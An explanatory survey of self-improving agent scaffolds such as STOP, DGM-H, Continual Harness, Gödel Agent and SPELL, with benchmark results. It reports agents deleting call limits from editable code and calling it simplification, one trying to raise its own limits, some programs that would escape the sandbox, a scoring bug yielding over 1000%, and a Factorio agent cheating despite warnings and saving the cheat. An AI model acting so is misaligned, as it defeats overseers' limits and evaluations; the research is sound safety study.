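The task in the main experiment was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label. A hidden rule picks some of the positions, and the label gives whether the number of ones in them is odd or even. If the hidden positions are 2 and 5, the string 0100100000 has two ones there, so its label is "even". A few of the labels are wrong. The program receives 100 labelled strings and must predict the labels of 20 new ones within a short time limit. Guessing gets half of them right on average.

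With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs with an average accuracy of about 61%. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on new instances rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, it received only a template with blanks in place of the task, so it could not write parity-specific tricks directly into the improver.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds on noisy parity, and used it unchanged on five other tasks. In 3SAT, a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In Maxcut, it must divide a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Quadratic assignment involves placing facilities at low cost, and string grid distance comes from a programming competition. The table shows the utility of the resulting programs, in percent.

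| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3SAT | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| Maxcut | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The improved improver won on all five tasks, and on 3SAT by a wide margin. Its simple code has the model generate a batch of candidates at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) and returns the best candidate overall. Another line is meant to adjust the temperatures based on the results, but it has no effect because the loop keeps using the original three values.

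Much of the gain therefore probably comes from trying more candidates and more varied ones. More calls alone may not be enough, since a human-written improver that used its whole budget on noisy parity, always building on the best version so far, scored only 64.2%.

### The improvers that GPT-4 wrote

The most common idea in GPT-4's improvers was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and develops each further. Genetic algorithms were also common, but many were useless because they mutated programs by changing random characters. The sensible versions had the language model write the mutations.

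Some improvers worked on one function at a time. If a program has five independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, a complete rewrite gets all five right only once in 32 attempts. An improver that can test the parts separately needs about two attempts for each. Other improvers used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on.

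These are standard search methods that GPT-4 did not invent. But it probably did not copy similar scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts, because researchers published them after this version's training data ended in 2021.

Later rounds mostly added smaller refinements, such as storing scores to avoid repeated tests. In one run, though, the idea of alternating between cautious and adventurous phases didn't appear until the seventh round. Still, nothing in the results suggests that self-improvement sped up. The experiments also lack a control in which the seed improver makes every revision, so they can't show how much the recursion contributed.

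### Decline with weaker models

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, and a new one can be worse than the one before. With GPT-3.5, average accuracy fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. With the open-weight model Mixtral, accuracy fell more slowly because most of Mixtral's changes were small and harmless.

One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how task performance can mislead the search. One kind of improver replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line. This often left a short solution intact but damaged longer programs, including the improver's own code.

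The other failure occurred when most attempts made solutions worse. An improver that mistakenly returned its input unchanged scored better than the others, so the search selected it. When such an improver receives its own code, it returns that unchanged too, and progress stops.

### How limits in editable code disappear

Zelikman and colleagues wanted to limit how often an improver could call the model and test solutions. At first they wrote the limits into the seed improver's prompt, which was part of the code that the model was revising. The model's revisions often removed the limits, and its output described this as a simplification.

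Selection made the problem worse. When nothing enforced the limits, most of the generated programs stayed within them at first. But a program that makes extra calls and runs extra tests finds better solutions, so the programs that exceeded the limits scored higher and the improver selected them.

An agent can delete a rule that constrains it without any intention to escape control. A model that rewrites a long program will sometimes drop a line by accident. If that line lowered the score, the version without it tends to be selected, and all later versions lack it too. Developers therefore can't count on a rule to survive if it reduces performance, the agent can edit it, and the evaluator doesn't check it.

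The solution was to move the limits into the description of the utility, which the improver receives but can't change, and to enforce them in the object the improver uses to call the model. At least one generated program then tried to create a new object with higher limits. In a separate test, a small fraction of the generated programs would have run code outside the sandbox.

Mistakes in the evaluator can have a similar effect. In an early version of the parity experiment, one program achieved an accuracy of over 1000%. It returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code accepted the array and probably compared every prediction with every label. With 20 test strings, this gives about 200 matches where there should be at most 20.

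### An editor inside the program it edits

STOP's improver only improves programs. An agent that reviews papers or trains robots also needs code for that work. *Hyperagents* (latest version November 2026) combines the improver and the task code in a single program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and an editor, which can rewrite the task agent and itself.

The full system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and chooses parents in a similar way. It drops the handwritten step in which o1 diagnosed the parent and specified what it should change. The first hyperagent is minimal. Its task agent makes one call to a model. Its editor has a command shell and a file editor, and is given the location of earlier results and the number of rounds remaining. The editor's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

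On Polyglot, DGM-H did about as well as the DGM. Over five runs, its median score on the search tasks rose from 14% to 34%, compared with 38% for the DGM. The more interesting tests are outside programming, and each 100-round run covered two of them together.

The first was paper review, in which the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, the agent wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the held-out task was to make it raise its torso as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and did the robotics task, while GPT-4o reviewed the papers. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks.

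| System | Paper review | Robotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The starting editor writes every edit, as in ADAS | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the gain in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 71. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from correcting the format. A later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, which suggests that blind guessing would score about 0.5. The experiment also did not control for GPT-4o's memory of public decisions, which may account for some of the remaining gain.

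The robotics result is easier to interpret. The obvious reward function measures the robot's height, and the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Jumping would take it higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which briefly lowers the reward. DGM-H almost always produced reward functions that led to jumping, while the adapted DGM often got stuck on ones that led only to standing.

The comparison with the fixed editor is the one that tests self-improvement, and DGM-H did significantly better on both tasks. But the starting editor was very weak, and in most runs it failed to fix the answer format within 100 rounds. The scoring rules increased the effect of this failure, because an agent that failed a short first test in either domain got no full evaluation in the other. DGM-H's lead over the DGM that people had adapted to these tasks was not statistically significant. The experiment shows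 that an editor can make up for a poor start by rewriting itself, but not that it ends up better than one people have carefully designed.

### Improvement@k

To measure editing skill separately, *Hyperagents* defines improvement@k. An editor M starts with a task agent A and makes up to k new agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed throughout. If E is the score on a set of tasks, then

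imp@k = the highest E(A′) among the new agents − E(A).

In the experiments, k was 50. The developers chose the agent with the best validation score and then measured it on held-out tasks, so the selection did not inflate the test result.

They used this measure to test whether an editor's skills carry over to a new subject. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics and set it to work on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations, so a gain of 0.10 counted as 0.06 in a child and 0.036 in a grandchild.

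They also transferred each part of the hyperagent separately. The table shows improvement@50 for the five runs, from lowest to highest.

| Part transferred | Five runs | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Editor only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

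This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can get better at making improvements as a separate skill. None of the five editors had worked on mathematics grading before, but all did well with a task agent that had learned nothing. Editors from the hand-adapted DGM produced a median improvement of zero.

The scores again start from zero because of the answer format, so improvement@50 includes gains from both fixing the format and grading better. In the one run where the task agent alone reached 0.56, much of the gain may have come from getting the format right. A transferred editor seems to save time more than it raises the final score. When DGM-H started from scratch on mathematics grading and could keep rewriting its editor, it reached 0.610 after 200 rounds.

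The developers used the same 200-round setting to test whether improvements compound. Starting from the transferred hyperagents, DGM-H reached 0.640. The difference of 0.03 was not statistically significant. With five runs, their test gives a significant result only if all five differ in the same direction, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is not good evidence that gains build on each other from one subject to the next. Within a single subject, improvement levelled off after a few hundred rounds at most.

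DGM-H also improved ProofAutoGrader, a strong human-designed grader for these problems. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the revised grader gave more solutions an intermediate grade.

Other recent systems also score the editor by its results. *Skill^∞* (2026) optimizes a "meta-skill", a set of instructions for improving an agent's skills, and scores it by the average gain in the skills it helps to improve. This score is close to STOP's meta-utility, and on a fixed set of tasks the two measures rank editors in the same order because every editor starts from the same solutions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI research and judges each version by its research results under a fixed budget, instead of using programming skill as a proxy.

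### The tools that editors built for themselves

The editors in DGM-H added several tools without being asked. Some wrote code to summarise earlier test results before each edit, or to track scores across versions. One advised itself to make major changes early on and only safe ones near the end, based on how many rounds were left.

Several programs kept notes. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 predicted 63% of conference decisions on papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only 38% of the papers that the conferences had accepted. Version 64 was more balanced and predicted 61% correctly. Version 66 predicted only 52% correctly because it accepted 94% of all papers. The editor attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt and replaced them with specific grounds for rejection.

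Such tools would be as useful in mathematics grading as in paper review, and the developers think this is why the editors' skills transferred. That is plausible, but they didn't remove individual tools to see which ones mattered. Some of the advantage could also come from extra computation, since an editor may make more model calls per round than the original did, up to a time limit.

### What hyperagents can't edit

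A hyperagent can change most of its scaffold. In both the task agent and the editor, it can edit:

- prompts and the code that reads the model's answers;
- tools, memory and logs;
- error handling and control flow;
- the number and arrangement of model calls, including retries.

The language model, the task data, the evaluator and the number of rounds stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing parents. The developers fixed these for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

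A preliminary experiment opened up one of the fixed parts, the choice of parents. It began with random selection, and the newest agent in the archive could replace that rule with its own. In all five runs, agents soon wrote versions of a well-known method called upper confidence bound selection. It adds a bonus to each agent's score that shrinks as the agent has more children:

bonus = w × √(ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1)),

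where w sets how much exploration counts. With 100 children in the archive and w = 1, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 2.1 and one with nine children gets 0.7. Later versions also rewarded variety, or explored more when progress stalled.

The median score, averaged over paper review and robotics, was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule from the main experiments. None of the differences was statistically significant. The developers suspect that the agents' rules became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

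## Agents that change themselves in the middle of a task

The DGM and its successors edit and test a copy of an agent, leaving the parent unchanged. Other agents edit the running version, so a change affects the task they are already working on.

An agent that changes itself during a task needs no search beforehand, whereas one run of the DGM's search cost about $22,000. The agent can also respond to a problem that is specific to one task or that appears only after hours of work. Some jobs can't be restarted to let an outer loop compare two scaffolds.

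The drawback is that nothing tests a change before it takes effect. Almost half of the DGM's edits broke the agent, but the search lost only one child agent each time. An agent that breaks itself while running has to keep working in that state, and it may have damaged its ability to make repairs. It is also harder to tell whether a change helped. An outer loop can run the old and new versions on the same tasks, but a running agent meets each situation once, so an edit may look good only because the next part of the task was easy.

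*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a compromise for agents in regular use. A new scaffold stays separate from the current one until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks that the new scaffold is valid, improves on current tasks and still handles earlier ones. None of the systems in the table has such a check. The table lists them by how much of themselves they can change, from least to most.

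| System | What can change | What triggers a change | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live-SWE-agent | tools | the model decides to write one, with a reminder after each step | as soon as the tool exists | until the task ends |
| Continual Harness | prompt, sub-agents, skills, memory | a regular review, or the agent's own decision | at the next step | the rest of the run, and later runs that load it |
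| Prime Agent | the same, except for a fixed base prompt | the agent's request, or a command that starts a review | at the next turn | one session, or later ones if saved globally |
| Gödel Agent | any of its functions, including those that edit it | the model chooses to update | at the next recursive call | until the program ends, unless saved |
| Self-programmed execution | the whole control program | every output of the model | immediately | until the next output, which can keep any part of it |

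### Tools written during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes two additions to mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line agent that works only through shell commands. The initial prompt now includes instructions for writing a tool, and a message after each command's output prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script, so the model can write it in one step and run it in the next, and the agent's loop stays the same.

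One such tool replaces text in a file. The usual shell command for this, `sed`, reports success even if the text doesn't occur in the file, so an agent may treat a bug as fixed when nothing has changed. The agent's own tool prints a warning in that case. For a project that manages library catalogues, the agent wrote a program to display records in MARC, a specialised catalogue format. The agent could hardly have predicted this need before looking at the problem.

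After each task, Live-SWE-agent discards the tools it wrote. Under Ren and colleagues' criterion, these tools are part of the temporary state X, so writing them is not self-modification. It would be if the agent saved the tools for later tasks, which Xia and colleagues suggest as a next step.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 70.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with plain mini-SWE-agent and 75.4% with Live-SWE-agent. The average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 3.4 points. Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but all four models improved.

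Xia and colleagues also tested the two additions separately on 50 tasks. The agent solved 62% without tool-writing, 64% with the initial instructions alone, and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders only raised the number of tools from 2.9 to 3.3 per task, so they may have helped by making the tools more relevant. But the full system led the plain agent by 14 points on these 50 tasks and by only 5 on all 500, so the small sample probably exaggerates the effect.

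Live-SWE-agent also beat the HGM on the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, by 65.0% to 56.7%. That result is weak evidence about live editing, because Live-SWE-agent started from a better scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Without any live editing, mini-SWE-agent solves 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini, the model that the HGM's agents used.

### Continual Harness and Prime Agent

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a project in which Gemini models played Pokémon games while people watched and improved the scaffold. In Continual Harness, the model that plays also does the people's work, in a second role called the Refiner.

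The agent begins with screenshots, a text map of the visible area, a set of buttons and a generic prompt. After a warm-up period, the Refiner reads the log at regular intervals and looks for problems such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or a lack of progress toward a goal. It then rewrites the system prompt, revises the sub-agents, turns successful action sequences into skills, repairs skills that crashed, and updates the memory. The new scaffold takes effect at the next step, and the game continues from the same point.

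The agent can make the same kinds of edit between reviews. The editing tools are fixed, so a bad edit can make the agent play worse but can't remove the tools it needs to correct the mistake.

In 24-hour runs of Pokémon Emerald, Karten and colleagues compared Continual Harness with the minimal scaffold it started from. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median Continual Harness run reached all 31 milestones for $130, while the minimal scaffold reached 98% of them for $215. The saving was less clear with the smaller Flash model. A version that began with the scaffold from an earlier run and kept revising it reached 80% for $42, compared with 77% for $30.

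Continual Harness closed more than half of the gap to a hand-designed scaffold for the game, which included a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. The hand-designed scaffold still needed fewer button presses. Continual Harness had trouble with long battles and with gyms that have a lot of dialogue.

In a follow-up post also titled *Continual Harness*, Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026) tested the system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. On 25 games, Continual Harness scored 20.5% at a cost of $774. Hermes Agent, using the same model, scored 8.3% at a cost of $5,674, although it completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64.

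Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes often wrote useful programs too, but it ran them once and then wrote similar ones. Only 0.07% of Hermes's tool calls saved anything to skills or memory.

The stopping rules exaggerate some of the differences. Continual Harness's game ended if the agent used more than five times as many actions as a person on one level, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. Hermes therefore had more chances to run up costs and to finish levels very slowly. Each agent also played each game only once, and the comparison did not include a version of Continual Harness with the Refiner turned off.

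Feng and colleagues identify misleading evidence as an unsolved problem. The Refiner may infer a false rule from a few events, and the agent will then act on it. For ARC-AGI-3, each memory therefore has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly).

Prime Agent, a general coding agent that Prime Intellect released in August 2026, uses Continual Harness. According to *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent applies edits only between turns, records the reason for each and keeps the earlier versions. It can add notes to its base prompt but can't rewrite the prompt itself. These precautions make a bad edit easier to find and undo, but they don't test whether an edit is good.

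Changes to a scaffold are easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights, as Ren and colleagues note, but restoring an old version of the scaffold doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. In a seven-day run of the factory-building game Factorio, Prime Agent reset the game world, lost four of the five technologies it had researched, and got them back only by researching them again.

Another Factorio run shows how a live edit can preserve bad behaviour. The agent discovered console commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite a recurring message against cheating, then saved the trick as a skill. An outer loop that only measured progress in the game would also have kept the skill, because it worked. The remedy is an independent check on how the agent got its results, which Karten and colleagues recommend along with giving the agent no more access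 than it needs.

Prime Agent's benchmark results do not show how much self-editing helps. The agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 30%, but the comparison scores are published results from other scaffolds, which also differ in how they run code, manage long contexts and use sub-agents.

### Replacing functions in a running program

Continual Harness can't change the code that runs its loop, but *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can do so through monkey patching, in which a program replaces its own functions in memory while it runs.

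A function that is already running normally finishes with its old code. If the agent's main loop were an ordinary loop that never ended, a replacement would never start. Gödel Agent's main function therefore calls itself to begin each new step. In simplified form:

```python
def improve(state):
    action = ask_model(state)
    state = execute(action, state)   # may replace improve itself
    return improve(state)
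```

Python looks up the name `improve` when it reaches the last line. If the action has just replaced that function, the next step runs the new one.

The model has four basic actions: read the agent's current code, measure its performance, change the code, and continue to the next step. Yin and colleagues write the process as

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g).

Here π is the code that does the task, I is the code that makes improvements, r is the latest score and g is the goal. ADAS would keep I the same throughout. Gödel Agent can test a change on validation tasks, but only if the model chooses to, and the change is already in force when the test runs.

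Yin and colleagues started Gödel Agent with a simple step-by-step prompt and compared it with ADAS on the same four benchmarks. The final agents ran on GPT-3.5. On mathematics problems in several languages, Gödel Agent solved 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for ADAS and 28.0% for the starting prompt. On the other three benchmarks, its lead over ADAS was 1.5 points or less, too small to count as a difference.

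A version without restrictions solved 90.6% of the mathematics problems, mainly because it started sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. In a separate test on the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers, the agent made six failed attempts to improve how it used the language model, then replaced the model with a search algorithm and solved every puzzle.

Live editing can make an agent worse or stop it from running. In 100 further runs on the mathematics problems, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 finished with a worse agent than they started with. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself.

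The model can usually fix an error in the task code because the improvement code catches it and shows the model the error message at the next step. Without error handling, the score on the mathematics problems fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. But if the broken code is the part that calls the model and applies its edits, the model cannot fix it. In the DGM, the same mistake would disable only one child agent.

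### Agentic machines

Even Gödel Agent starts with a loop that people wrote. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) asks whether an agent needs such a loop. In self-programmed execution (SPE), the model's output is the control program. The software around the model runs this program but doesn't determine what happens next.

O'Connor makes the difference precise with a definition. An agentic machine is a triple (S, p, h):

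- S is the set of states the machine can be in;
- p is the prompt function, which gives the prompt p(x) that the model receives in state x;
- h is the transition function, which takes a state x and the model's output c and gives the next state, h(x, c).

The function h can also give two special results, one if the machine halts and one if it runs forever without calling the model again. (The letter p stood for the prompts themselves in the notation of Ren and colleagues.)

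In Ark, the state includes the user's request, the list of steps and the project's files. The function p assembles the prompt, and h checks the model's output, runs the chosen tool and records the result. The model influences the next state but can't choose it freely. For instance, every later prompt in the run will begin with the same 33-line system prompt, whatever the model writes.

In an SPE state, by contrast, the model can move the machine to any state with a single output. To see what this requires, suppose a machine has only the states 0 and 1, the prompt shows the current state, and the model answers 0 or 1.

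- If h(x, c) is x + c, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, the model can reach both states from either one, so both are SPE states.
- If h(x, c) is x × c, the model can reach both states from 1, but it can never leave 0. Only 1 is an SPE state.
- If h(x, c) is x, the output has no effect and there are no SPE states.

The full definition is slightly looser, because the model only has to be able to reach every state in an equivalent copy of the machine. A copy of a machine (S′, p′, h′) inside (S, p, h) is a function e that sends different states to different states and satisfies

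p(e(x)) = p′(x) and h(e(x), c) = e(h′(x, c)).

The original and the copy thus produce the same prompts after any sequence of outputs, and the model can't tell them apart.

O'Connor then proves that a very short program is an SPE state:

let c = lm q in eval c

The machine sends the prompt q to the model and runs the output, c, as a program. The model can reach any state of this machine, because every state is a program that is about to call the model. The model only has to write out that program, and `eval` runs it.

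The model could also write any ordinary agent loop, including Ark's, and hand control to it. It might then be unable to take back control, like the machine that reaches 0 in the multiplication example. The theorem is about which programs are possible and doesn't imply that a model will write good ones.

SPE moves the control logic that normally belongs to the scaffold into the temporary state X. The model can then rewrite its control program at every turn, but because X is temporary, this is not self-modification by Ren and colleagues' criterion unless something saves the program for later tasks.

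### SPELL and the problem of repeated actions

To put this into practice, O'Connor wrote a programming language called SPELL, a dialect of Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as the lists they work on, which makes it easy for a program to edit its own text. A SPELL program needs to do this because its text is also the model's context. To keep a record of what happened in one turn, the model has to include it in the program for the next.

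If the second program contains the first, running it repeats everything the first one did. It would read the same file and call the model again, in an endless loop. If the first program had sent an email, the second would send another.

The sketch below shows SPELL's solution for an agent that summarises a file. It follows the structure of a SPELL program but simplifies the function names.

```clojure
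(quine completion
  (eval
    (do
      (def plan "Read README.md, then summarise it.")
      '(self-call (add-to completion (read-file "README.md"))) ; turn 1
      (def observation "This is a small web store ...")       ; file contents
      '(finish "README.md describes a small web store."))))   ; turn 2
```

`quine` makes the program's own text available as `completion`. An apostrophe marks an expression as data, so it doesn't run by itself. The `do` block returns its last expression, and `eval` runs only that one.

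In the first turn, the program ended with the `self-call` line, which read the file, added its contents to the program's text and sent the result to the model. In the second turn, the model continued the text with the `finish` line. The model could still read the `self-call` line, but that line had no effect because it was no longer last.

Each program also starts with fresh variables. Otherwise, a later program could overwrite a value needed by an earlier one that is still waiting for it to finish.

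### How SPELL compares with ordinary agents

No model has been trained in SPELL, so models have to learn it from the prompt. O'Connor tested six models on 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.1 and 31 from SWE-bench Lite. All six solved at least 12 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and all but Qwen3.7 Plus solved at least 12 of the SWE-bench tasks.

The main comparison was with Codex, using GPT-5.4 in both. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

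| Benchmark | Reasoning effort | SPELL | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 1.1 | high | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | medium | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| SWE-bench Lite | high | 57.0 | 61.7 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | medium | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| AppWorld | medium | 42.1 | 63.2 |

SPELL came close to Codex on programming but did much worse on AppWorld. It cost less than Codex on the programming benchmarks, and about half as much on Terminal-Bench at high effort. At medium effort, it processed 7 million tokens on Terminal-Bench to Codex's 51 million, partly because the model removed old tool results from its context. But mini-SWE-agent, which runs a simple fixed loop, also did well. At medium effort, it solved 44 of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks for $31, while SPELL solved 36 for $26.

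These results may underestimate SPE, since GPT-5.4's training probably suits Codex. The models also made little use of their freedom. Most programs imitated an ordinary agent loop, with one model call per turn. GPT-5.4 combined several tool calls in one program and dropped results it no longer needed, which SPELL's instructions encouraged. It almost never delegated work to copies of itself, and its two attempts probably did harm.

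GPT-5.4 could write more complex programs when the task required it. In one test, it had to collect three sealed bids from separate calls to the model and pick the highest, which it did in all eight trials. In another, it had to pass a sentence through a chain of calls that each rephrased it, and it succeeded in only four of eight trials.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, take a less radical approach. They keep the loop fixed but give the model access to the prompt and the full history as variables in its code. On AppWorld, their agent revised its own prompt and tools from one task to the next and solved 74% of the tasks. ACE solved 70%, and an agent with the same loop and sub-agents but without those variables solved 71%. The variables therefore made only a small difference, about three percentage points.

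### Models that are too weak to edit themselves

Live editing can make a weak model perform much worse. On the 50 tasks where tool-writing raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76%, GPT-5-Nano's fell from 44% to 14%. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-5-Nano didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. In Pokémon Emerald, Gemini's smallest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold but 3% to 13% with the versions of Continual Harness.

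STOP also made programs worse when it ran on GPT-3.5, so an outer loop does not always prevent this. But an outer loop that keeps the original agent can at least return it if every edit fails, a fallback GPT-5-Nano did not have within a task.

How capable an agent must be depends on how much it has to manage. GPT-5.4 handled ordinary SPELL programs but succeeded in only 9 of 24 trials when it had to coordinate several copies of itself running at once. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after O'Connor's main experiments, succeeded in 22.

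## What produces the gains

An agent's score can rise during a search for at least four reasons:

- The edits repair the weaknesses that earlier failures revealed.
- The edits hurt about as often as they help, but the outer loop keeps the good ones.
- The new scaffold fits the particular tasks used in the search.
- The new scaffold spends more computation on each task.

Scores rise in the same way whether the gains come from repair, selection, fitting the scaffold to the search tasks, or extra computation. Repair and selection can both produce an agent that is really better. A scaffold that fits the search tasks loses its advantage on other tasks. Extra computation raises scores, but a user could often get the same benefit by running the original agent several times.

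### Whether an edit repairs the failure behind it

Most edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) start from one task that the parent agent failed. An October 2026 analysis by He uses the public logs of six DGM runs to test whether the choice of failed task affects the edit. The runs cover the full system, a version in which the starting agent writes every edit, and a version without an archive, each on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

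The DGM randomly picks which of the parent's failed tasks o1 diagnoses, so the parent's other failures can serve as a control group. If an edit responds to the diagnosed failure, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. The idea goes back to 1943, when Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

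For each edit, let y be 1 if the child solves the task shown to o1 and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the share of the parent's failures that the child solves. If the choice of task makes no difference, y equals q on average. For example, if a child solves 3 of its parent's 30 failures, the task shown has a 10% chance of being one of the three. The sum of q over all edits is the number of shown tasks that the children would be expected to solve by chance.

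In 145 cases, the child worked and attempted the failed task that prompted its edit. It solved that task in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the tasks that prompted the edits and 11.6% for the parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the logs contain no sign that an edit is more likely to fix the failure that prompted it than the parent's other failures.

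The main test in He's paper works like a series of fair bets that the child will solve the task shown. Each edit multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(y − q), where λ sets the size of the bet, and the test averages the outcome over 20 values of λ. If the choice of task makes no difference, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. On the DGM's logs, the bettor ends with $0.15. A simpler test on the same data would have had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage.

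The edits may still have been useful. The DGM instructs o1 to propose a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures from two projects with the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Such an edit helps with many tasks, so it would not particularly favour the task that prompted it. He points out that the test can't detect a benefit spread equally over all failures. One has to look at the scores to find out whether the edits helped at all.

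### Selection among good and bad edits

Out of 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical edit in the full DGM led the agent to solve about 7 that it had failed before and fail about 6 that it had solved. Over 39 edits, the score rose by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could be zero. The best agent is six edits away from the starting agent and scores 30 points higher. Even if each of those edits had added 1.1 points, together they would explain only about 7 points of that difference.

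The run without an archive gives another estimate of the average gain per working edit. In that run, every working child replaced its parent, whatever its score, so the final score reflects the sum of all edits. The score started at 20.0% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 iterations. In He's simulations, an average gain of more than about half a point would almost certainly have taken it above that.

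But the effects of individual edits varied a lot, which selection can exploit. Part of the variation is test noise, which He estimates at 3.3 points or less from the run without an archive. This leaves a real standard deviation of about √(7.2² − 3.3²) = 6.4 points. An edit one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 6 points that later edits can build on, while an equally bad edit wastes only one child agent.

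He simulated the three SWE-bench runs assuming that edits have an average effect of zero. He took the spread of effects, the share of edits that produce a working agent and the test noise from the real logs, and used the DGM's rules for choosing parents. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Version | Average change per edit | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations | Middle 90% of simulations |
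| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | +1.1 | 50 | 51 | 37–65 |
| The starting agent writes every edit | −0.7 | 39 | 44 | 31–59 |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23 | 24 | 23–27 |

Selection alone is thus enough to produce the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%, but the simulation doesn't show that selection produced all of it. The simulation uses numbers from the same runs that it reproduces, and its ranges are wide enough that the edits may also have helped slightly on average.

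The simulated agents really are better, not just lucky in their scores, because individual edits have real effects even though the average effect is zero. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, where it had not evolved, so luck can't account for most of its gain. The language model is still necessary when its edits have an average effect of zero, because random changes to a program's characters would nearly always break it, leaving almost no working agents to select from.

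Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provide separate evidence that an edit's value is hard to predict. They tested 96 edits and fitted a formula that predicts an edited agent's score from the text of the edit and the parent's score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Even so, when they used the formula to choose edits and then kept the agent with the best test result, that agent beat the starting agent by 4.3 to 7.8 points on held-out programming tasks. Each figure is an average of 12 runs, far more than most studies in this field use.

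### What self-editing adds

The full DGM scored 11 points higher than the version in which the starting agent wrote every edit, and its developers attributed the gap to improvements that build on each other. One analysis, however, found no evidence that better agents write better edits. The average effect of an edit did not grow with the parent agent's score, and it fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

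Self-editing produced working agents more often than having the starting agent write every edit. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, and the rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent wrote every edit, 33% succeeded, and the rate fell from 42% to 23% as the agents it edited changed. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% without it.

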